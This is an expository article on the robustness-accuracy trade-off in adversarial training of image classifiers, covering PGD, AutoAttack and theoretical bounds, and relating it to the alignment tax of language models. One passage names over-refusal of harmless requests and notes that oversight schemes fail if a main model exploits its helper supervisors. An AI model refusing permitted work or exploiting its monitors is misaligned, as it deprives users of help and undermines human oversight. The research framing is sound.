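# The robustness–accuracy trade-off in adversarial training and what it implies for the cost of aligning language models

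## Adversarial training and the cost it imposes

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to inputs that someone has altered to fool it. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and then trains it on the altered inputs. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which give each picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial training makes attacks on these classifiers succeed much less often, but the classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. From 2018, some researchers argued that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Others have since traced much of it to limited data, small models and imperfect training methods. The disagreement also interests people who work on language models, because safety training may make those models less capable or less helpful too.

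### Classifiers, attacks and threat models

A classifier scores every label on its list and returns the one with the highest score. The scores depend on its weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the classifier labels a set of example pictures correctly. Researchers then test it on new pictures. Its standard accuracy, also called clean or natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test pictures it labels correctly. Most of the pictures used in this field come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

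An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that models misclassify adversarial examples much more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. The attacker chooses the direction of every change, so tiny changes to the about three thousand colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can add up to a wrong label.

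Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. The most common one lets the attacker change each colour value by at most a fixed amount, ε. The usual limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, where 255 is the full range of a colour value. The attacker normally knows the classifier's weights. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers pick ε small enough that the true label should stay the same, and it calls robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that resists them may still fail when someone rotates the picture or shifts its colours.

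### The min–max objective

Write θ for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the distribution D from which the pictures come:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

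Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the average. If S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, the adversarial version is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights. Training defends against this attack by solving the outer minimum, which means finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst such change. A small adversarial loss is a guarantee because it bounds the loss for every change in S.

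The attacker can always leave the input unchanged (δ = 0), so for any given weights the adversarial loss is at least as large as the standard loss. Driving the adversarial loss to zero would therefore drive the standard loss to zero too. But training never brings the adversarial loss on new pictures close to zero, and when some loss remains, the weights that minimise it may not minimise the standard loss, which is why accuracy drops.

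### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each iteration applies the rule

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns the picture to the allowed region whenever a step has left it.

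In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ε was 8 and the attack took seven steps of size 2. At each training step, the program adds a random change within the limit to each picture in a small batch. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The program moves every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection brings any value more than 8 from the original back to that limit. After seven rounds, the program has approximately the worst version of each picture. Only then does it compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. It repeats the attack on the next batch using the new weights. Each update takes seven extra gradient computations, so training needs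 roughly eight times the computation of standard training.

Danskin's theorem guarantees that a weight update computed at the altered picture improves the min–max objective if the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD.

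### How far to trust a robustness figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly even after the worst change the threat model allows. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, and Croce and colleagues point out that for the usual threat models it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack may miss a change that would cause an error, so the published number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

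Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained a large ImageNet network against attacks that take a single gradient step. Standard accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a one-step attack rose from about 30% to about 74%. But under an iterative attack with the largest ε they tried, accuracy was 1.5%, against 0.7% for the normally trained network. Any report of a small loss in standard accuracy needs the same check against stronger attacks, because an ineffective defence can easily leave standard accuracy unchanged.

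Some defences fail less visibly, by spoiling the gradients that attacks follow even though small changes to the input can still fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an especially simple case, in which all of a classifier's scores are multiplied by a large constant. This changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it makes the classifier so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

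AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One maximises the usual loss, and the other maximises a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The variety matters in practice. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the whole set reduced it to 40.22%.

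Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained network dropped only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the most robust models in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training.

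RobustBench, a public leaderboard, standardises this evaluation by fixing the dataset and ε, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, since these features often defeat standard attacks without adding robustness. They also publish a lower figure whenever someone finds a stronger attack. One entry's accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, so an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy.

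### The result that set the problem

Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture both ways. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, set out the comparison that much of the later debate tries to explain:

| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
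| Robust accuracy, training images | not given | 100% |
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 42.3 points and lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. The accuracy cost is this drop in standard accuracy between a normally trained model and a comparable adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy here is measured under a 20-step PGD attack, where the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. The same network scored 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 56.1% under a one-step attack.

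Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary test data instead of lowering it. They suggest that adversarial training reduces overfitting, which helps when labelled data are scarce but hurts when the model already struggles to fit its training data. This explanation does not account well for the CIFAR-10 result, because that network labelled every training image correctly and still lost accuracy on new ones.

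Later papers seldom report a normally trained baseline, which makes the accuracy loss from adversarial training hard to measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied published baselines for 186 robust models from RobustBench. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 points below their baselines on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 below on ImageNet at the usual perturbation limits, and 17.5 below on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Only two models beat their baseline, each by about 0.4 points. For about half the models, the baseline comes from a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the average losses are 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These may still be underestimates, since many of the robust models trained on extra images, which tend to raise standard accuracy as well.

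### Alignment tax and over-refusal

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. The alignment tax is whatever capability, helpfulness or efficiency a model loses by being made safe or aligned. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance from the expense of alignment work and from delay before release. Lost performance is analogous to the loss of accuracy in adversarial training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. This part of the tax can be negative. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter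 model trained to follow instructions to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. Another component of the tax is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. An example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

People look to image classifiers for a precedent because, as with language models, developers train them to behave well on hostile inputs and then find out how their behaviour on ordinary inputs has changed. Classifiers offer precise definitions, a shared test and years of measurements, while language models have no agreed counterpart to ε. Robustness also bears directly on alignment. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research organisation FAR AI, warns that robustness may keep lagging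 behind average performance as models improve. Many alignment proposals use helper models to supervise a main model, and they fail if the main model can exploit the helpers. Such proposals would therefore need robust helpers, and any trade-offs in making the helpers robust would be part of aligning the main model.

Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept a large alignment tax unless someone enforces common standards. If better methods can remove the tax, the main need is for research, but a permanent tax would make the case for enforcement much stronger.

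### Inherent and contingent trade-offs

A trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is inherent if the task and threat model make it unavoidable for any classifier, whatever its data, size or training. It is contingent if it arises from the training method or from limited data, model size or compute, and can shrink when these improve.

A small example shows how an inherent trade-off can arise. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by less than ε in every colour value. A classifier that labels both correctly is robust on neither, because an attacker can turn each picture into the other. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture within ε of the cat resists all attacks on the cat picture but gets the dog wrong. On this pair, the choice is between 100% standard accuracy with 0% robust accuracy, and 50% of each. More training data would not help. The conflict disappears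 when ε is small enough, so the trade-off is inherent only to a particular task under a particular threat model.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that the CIFAR-10 result is of this kind. They argue that researchers normally choose changes too small to alter the right answer, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. They also think the network was large enough to represent one, since it reached 100% standard and robust accuracy on the training images. They therefore attribute the loss to poor generalisation from training images to new ones, which usually improves with more data. But a large network can memorise 50,000 images, so perfect training accuracy does not establish that a network of that size could be accurate and robust on every picture of the same kind.

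The averages in VanillaBench also cannot show whether the trade-off is inherent or due to a shared shortage of data, since either would leave a gap in nearly every model. Both could contribute. More data or a better method might recover some of the 7.9 points that Mądry's network lost, while the rest might be impossible for any classifier to recover at that ε.

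## Theorems in which no classifier is both accurate and robust

For artificial tasks, theorists can determine whether a trade-off is inherent. Once they specify how often each pair of input and label occurs, they can calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach, with and without an attacker.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built the best-known task of this kind. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

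$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p. The other d features are weak. Each is a random number with mean η for one class and −η for the other, and standard deviation 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to ε.

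Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them shrinks the noise by a factor of √d = 100, so the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, so a classifier that uses this sign has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

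The attacker can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Averaging the features cancels most of their noise, but it doesn't cancel these changes, because they all push in the same direction. The mean of the average becomes −0.03y, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of +1 or −1.

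Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which of these classifiers training would produce. They studied a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features, and assumed a slightly larger η (at least 0.04 for this d). Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives standard and robust accuracy of p. For each unit of weight, a weak feature adds η to the average score of the correct class, but the attacker can subtract ε, which is at least twice as large. Adversarial training therefore removes all weight from the weak features. With the numbers above, moving from the weak features to the strong one lowers standard accuracy by about 4.9 points.

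### A bound for every classifier

Let δ now stand for an error rate. The main theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof uses a single attack, which leaves x₁ alone and subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature. After this attack, the weak features of a +1 input have the same distribution as those of an unattacked −1 input, and vice versa, so a classifier cannot tell from the weak features whether an attack has taken place.

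On ordinary inputs, the strong feature agrees with the weak ones about the class with probability p. Let A be the classifier's error rate on these inputs, and B its error rate on the inputs where the strong feature is wrong. Its standard error is

$$pA + (1-p)B \;\le\; \delta$$

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class. With probability p the strong feature is still right, so the two kinds of feature disagree. The classifier is then correct only if it follows the strong feature, and following the strong feature is exactly the mistake it makes with probability B on ordinary inputs. With probability 1 − p all the features point to the wrong class, and the classifier is correct only if it contradicts all of them, which happens with probability A. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

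$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the middle step uses the fact that p is at least one half.

For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1−p) is 19, because following the weak features when they disagree with the strong feature helps on the 5% of ordinary inputs where the strong feature is wrong and hurts on the 95% of attacked inputs where it is right. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. No classifier has higher robust accuracy, since robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

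### The assumptions behind the bound

More training data would not remove this conflict, because the error rates in the proof are for the whole distribution and don't depend on a training set. With unlimited data, a learner could find p and η exactly and build the most accurate classifier possible. That classifier uses both x₁ and the weak features and has a standard accuracy of about 99.95% but a robust accuracy below 1%.

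The theorem does depend heavily on the attacker's strength. An attack of 2η is just enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. Weaker attacks leave some of the signal in place, as the averaging classifier shows when η stays at 0.03:

| ε | Robust accuracy, average of weak features | Robust accuracy, strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
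| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

At ε = 0.01, the averaging classifier is both more accurate and more robust than the strong feature, x₁, so little conflict remains between the two goals. The conflict disappears if p = 1, because x₁ then always gives the right answer.

An ε of 0.06 is small compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, but the attacker applies it to 10,000 features at once. The changes add up to a Euclidean distance of 6, which is also the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features. Individual examples from different classes are much further apart than the attack can reach. Two drawn at random differ by more than 0.06 in over 9,000 of their weak features. A researcher who measured the distances between examples would therefore find the classes well separated and could miss the conflict between accuracy and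 robustness.

### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error is one minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error is one minus the standard accuracy. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. The equation holds for every classifier because an attack succeeds when either the answer was already wrong or a permitted change moves the input across the boundary.

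In Mądry's two CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training cut the measured boundary error from 91.7% to 41.5% but raised the natural error. Zhang and colleagues designed the training method TRADES to balance the two errors.

They also give an example in which the most accurate classifier has the highest possible robust error. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the line is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error. But every point lies within ε of the edge of a stripe, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs but has no boundary for an attacker to cross, so its robust error is 1/2.

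Wider stripes remove the trade-off but not the robust error. If the stripes are 0.1 wide and ε is 0.01, the classifier that follows them is perfectly accurate but still vulnerable near the nine edges, and its robust error is 18%. No other classifier can have a lower robust error, because two points on opposite sides of an edge and no more than 2ε apart cannot both be safe. A trade-off arises only when the boundaries that minimize robust error differ from those that minimize ordinary error.

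### Gaussian classes

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, calculated exactly where the best boundary goes for two Gaussian classes. The inputs of class +1 scatter around a point μ and those of class −1 around −μ, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Class +1 makes up a share π of all inputs. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, which is less than the length of μ. With q = ln((1−π)/π), the most accurate and the most robust classifiers answer "+1" when, respectively,

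$$x^\top\mu > \frac{q}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^\top\mu\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right) > \frac{q}{2}$$

The worst attack pushes every input straight towards the other class. Defending against it is therefore equivalent to ordinary classification with each class centre moved ε closer to the other. Each input then provides weaker evidence of its class, so the relative frequency of the classes matters more and the boundary shifts towards the rarer class.

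If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two rules are identical. Attacks still cause errors, but robustness costs no standard accuracy. If one class is more common, no classifier is best on both measures. Dobriban and colleagues plot the case where μ has length 1, π is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, for which their formulas give these accuracies:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
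|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Most robust | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always answers with the common class | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With two classes, the conflict between accuracy and robustness is small. Even against an attacker who can move an input half the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the two centres, the most robust classifier gives up only 2.5 points of accuracy. The effect can be larger with three classes. In one example, the middle class contains 30% of the inputs, and the most robust classifier never predicts it.

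These results also cover neural networks of any size. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier in the two-class problem, some linear classifier is at least as accurate and at least as robust. An attack effectively expands a classifier's error region by ε in every direction. Among regions that contain the same share of a Gaussian distribution, those with a flat edge gain the least probability from this expansion, so a curved boundary doesn't help.

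Equally common classes avoid the trade-off here only because the noise is the same in every direction and the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) describes an attacker who can instead change each feature by ε, which lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear defence against this attack shrinks each feature's mean by ε before using it as a weight, and drops every feature whose mean is smaller than ε. This reproduces the result of Tsipras and colleagues, whose weak features have a mean of 0.03 and get no weight when ε is 0.06.

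### Unequal noise and in-context learning

When noise differs between features, accuracy and robustness conflict even if the classes are equally common and the attack is Euclidean. If feature i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ, and the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives it the weight μᵢ/λᵢ. The most robust classifier gives it μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the strength of the attack. The accurate classifier gives large weights to features with little noise because they are very informative, but a small change can erase their signal.

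Suppose one feature has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Each predicts the label equally well. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first. Its standard accuracy is 99.8%, but an attacker who can move the input by a distance of 1 can make it misclassify almost every input. The most robust classifier gives the second feature about a fifth of the weight of the first. Its standard accuracy is 97.9% and its robust accuracy is 84.6%.

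*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends this analysis to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer can learn in context, picking up a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In Kumano's setting, the examples are labeled lists of numbers, and the model must label one more list, which an attacker may have altered. Each task is a randomly rotated version of the same pair of Gaussian classes. The model is a simplified "linear" transformer, which lacks the usual softmax step.

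Kumano proves that adversarial training across many such tasks produces a model that approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new ones. The price is standard accuracy. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which holds the variances λᵢ, let h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ be the robust weights, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With unlimited tasks and examples, the increase in standard error over the best possible classifier is exactly

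$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu}\right)$$

For the two features above, the loss is 1.8 percentage points. It is zero if every direction that carries information about the label has the same variance, and positive otherwise. Robustness also requires more examples in the input. In one high-dimensional setting, a single example is enough to come within a fixed margin of the best standard accuracy, but the number needed to come equally close to the best robust accuracy grows with the square root of the number of features.

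Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to distinguish pairs of image classes. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the typical variation between runs. The theorem alone does not explain these losses, since the training data were limited and the images were not Gaussian. The theorem is also of limited relevance to language models, because its attacker shifts numbers by a bounded distance rather than rewriting text.

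### Linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found a similar conflict where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true value is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights are θ₀ and the model's weights are θ̂. An attacker who can move the features by a Euclidean distance ε can increase the absolute size of any prediction error by ε‖θ̂‖. Apart from a scaling factor, the average squared errors without and with an attack are

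$$\text{SR} = \sigma^2 + \|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|^2, \qquad \text{AR} = \text{SR} + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\hat\theta\|\sqrt{\text{SR}} + \varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta\|^2$$

The true weights minimise SR. An attacker's change to the input moves the prediction less when the weights are smaller, so the model that minimises AR uses the true weights scaled down. If σ and the length of θ₀ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, the true weights give an SR of 1 and an AR of 2.05. Scaling them to about 52% of their original size raises SR to 1.23 and lowers AR to 1.76. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) derives a comparable trade-off curve for an attacker who can shift the whole distribution of inputs.

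In this model, more data makes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy easier to see. When there are fewer training examples than weights, moderate adversarial training lowers the standard error, because shrinking the weights also reduces overfitting. With ten examples per weight, this benefit almost disappears, and stronger adversarial training soon raises the standard error. As the data grow without limit, adversarial training reaches the best possible trade-off between standard and robust error, but the trade-off remains. An accuracy loss that shrinks with more data would therefore suggest a different cause.

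### How far a robust boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the decision boundaries of the most accurate classifier and the most robust one, for two classes and with no restriction on the classifier's form. The robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the accurate boundary if the accurate boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Neither rate can be improved in general.

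The proof assumes that the two classes have continuous densities and that one class becomes clearly denser than the other away from the accurate boundary. A robust boundary is in the best place only if shifting it slightly would gain as many inputs from one class as it loses from the other. For an attack of size ε, the density of one class a distance ε inside the boundary must therefore roughly equal the density of the other class a distance ε outside it. Far from the accurate boundary, one class dominates, so these densities cannot balance.

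The Gaussian example with unequal classes behaves this way. At ε = 0.5, the boundary moves by 0.69 and standard accuracy falls by 2.5 points. At ε = 0.05, the boundary moves by 0.04 and accuracy falls by only about 0.01 points. The accuracy loss shrinks faster than the shift because the two classes are almost equally dense near the accurate boundary, so changing the predicted class there barely affects accuracy.

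Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as a limit on linear classifiers and argue that more flexible classifiers lose only a bounded amount. But Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, however flexible. The two results are compatible because the constants in Morris and colleagues' bound depend on the task and can grow with the number of features. For a smooth boundary, the constant is proportional to that number if other properties of the classes stay fixed. With 10,000 features, a small change to each one can still move the boundary a long way.

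The same dependence makes the limit hard to apply to images. For CIFAR-10, multiplying the 3,072 colour values by the usual ε of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) gives about 96. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound therefore allows a shift far larger than the range of any colour value. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but at this ε the number of pictures required would be nearly seven thousand digits long. Their result shows that the distortion vanishes as ε shrinks, but not that 8/255 is small enough to make it negligible.

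### From artificial tasks to natural images

Tsipras and colleagues derive their bound from a distribution they chose, and nobody knows the corresponding distribution for photographs. To apply the theorem to CIFAR-10, one would have to show that the features an attacker cannot reverse leave some pictures ambiguous, and that a change of 8/255 can make all the other features look like those of another class. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can be both robust and very accurate on their task, whereas such a classifier is commonly assumed to exist for standard datasets. They reply that people, the usual example of such a classifier, score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may still depend on such patterns and lose accuracy when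 adversarial training removes them, in which case the trade-off would be contingent on the models used.

Their experiments show that models use weak features in real data. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard dataset of digits. Normal training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. A normally trained classifier was more robust when it used only the most informative pixels, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results match the artificial task. But a linear classifier can only add up individual pixels, whereas a deeper network might recognise a seven by its shape, which small changes to the pixels would not alter.

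Adversarially trained deep networks also lose more standard accuracy as the attack grows. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues' network had a standard accuracy of 92.2% with normal training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% at ε = 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the loss was negligible at ε = 0.1 and about two points at ε = 0.3. This pattern could come from an inherent conflict that sets in as ε grows, or from a shortage of data, if resisting larger changes takes more examples to learn. Javanmard and colleagues, who proved that the conflict is unavoidable in linear regression, note that many natural problems clearly have a predictor with optimal standard accuracy and high robust accuracy.

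## Whether real images force the trade-off

In the theorems above, accuracy and robustness conflict because an attacker can make inputs of one class look like inputs of another. Researchers have looked for the same conflict in photographs by measuring the distances between images in a dataset and testing which features networks learn from them.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs x and x′ from different classes satisfy

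$$\operatorname{dist}(x, x') \ge 2r$$

The distance here is the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the usual attacker. For every training image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label. They did the same for every test image, again searching the training images. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual ε |
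|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attacker can turn two images into the same picture only if the images are within 2ε of each other. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062, less than a third of the smallest distance found. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few training images, including three Restricted ImageNet pictures that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can label both copies correctly, but such cases are very rare in a training set of more than 250,000 images.

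### A perfect classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues prove that for any r-separated distribution, some classifier labels every input correctly and still does so after any change of size r or less. It measures the distance from the input to each class and answers with the nearest class. If X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all inputs in class i, the classifier picks the class with the smallest value of

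$$f_i(x) = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x, X^{(i)})}{r}$$

An input x of class y is at distance zero from its own class, so f_y(x) = 0. The other classes are at least 2r away, so f_j(x) ≥ 2 for every other class j. Moving x by at most r changes its distance to any class by at most r, and therefore changes each score by at most 1. For the altered input x′,

$$f_y(x') \le 1 \le f_j(x')$$

and the correct class still has the smallest score, apart from a possible tie when the classes are exactly 2r apart. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other.

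Yang and colleagues conclude from the measurements and the theorem that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They attribute it to current training methods.

### What a separated sample leaves open

The theorem is about every picture that could occur, while the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but reply that if pictures from different classes do come close, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be possible.

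One of their checks shows how little the measurement establishes. To confirm that the true labels separate the images better, they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured again. The smallest distance between images with different labels fell to 0.125 among training images and 0.098 from test to training images, but both are still above 0.062. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled training images too, although nobody could predict a new image's random label better than by guessing. The distances stay large because each image has 3,072 colour values, and two different photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one.

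Pixel distance also predicts the class of a new image poorly. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.475 with random ones. If images were much closer to their own class than to others, random labels would have reduced this distance far more. The classifier in the proof avoids this problem because it is defined using every possible image of each class, including the ones it labels.

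Yang and colleagues argue that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to real images because the classes in the theorem's task are not separated. The task's Gaussian noise is unbounded, so inputs from opposite classes can be arbitrarily close. But a sample from this task would easily pass the separation test that Yang and colleagues apply to real images. Among 50,000 inputs, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over 60 times the attacker's limit.

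Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could have on a given sample. If two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them. They formed as many such pairs as possible, using each image at most once. With k images in each of two classes and m pairs, the lowest possible robust error is m/(2k).

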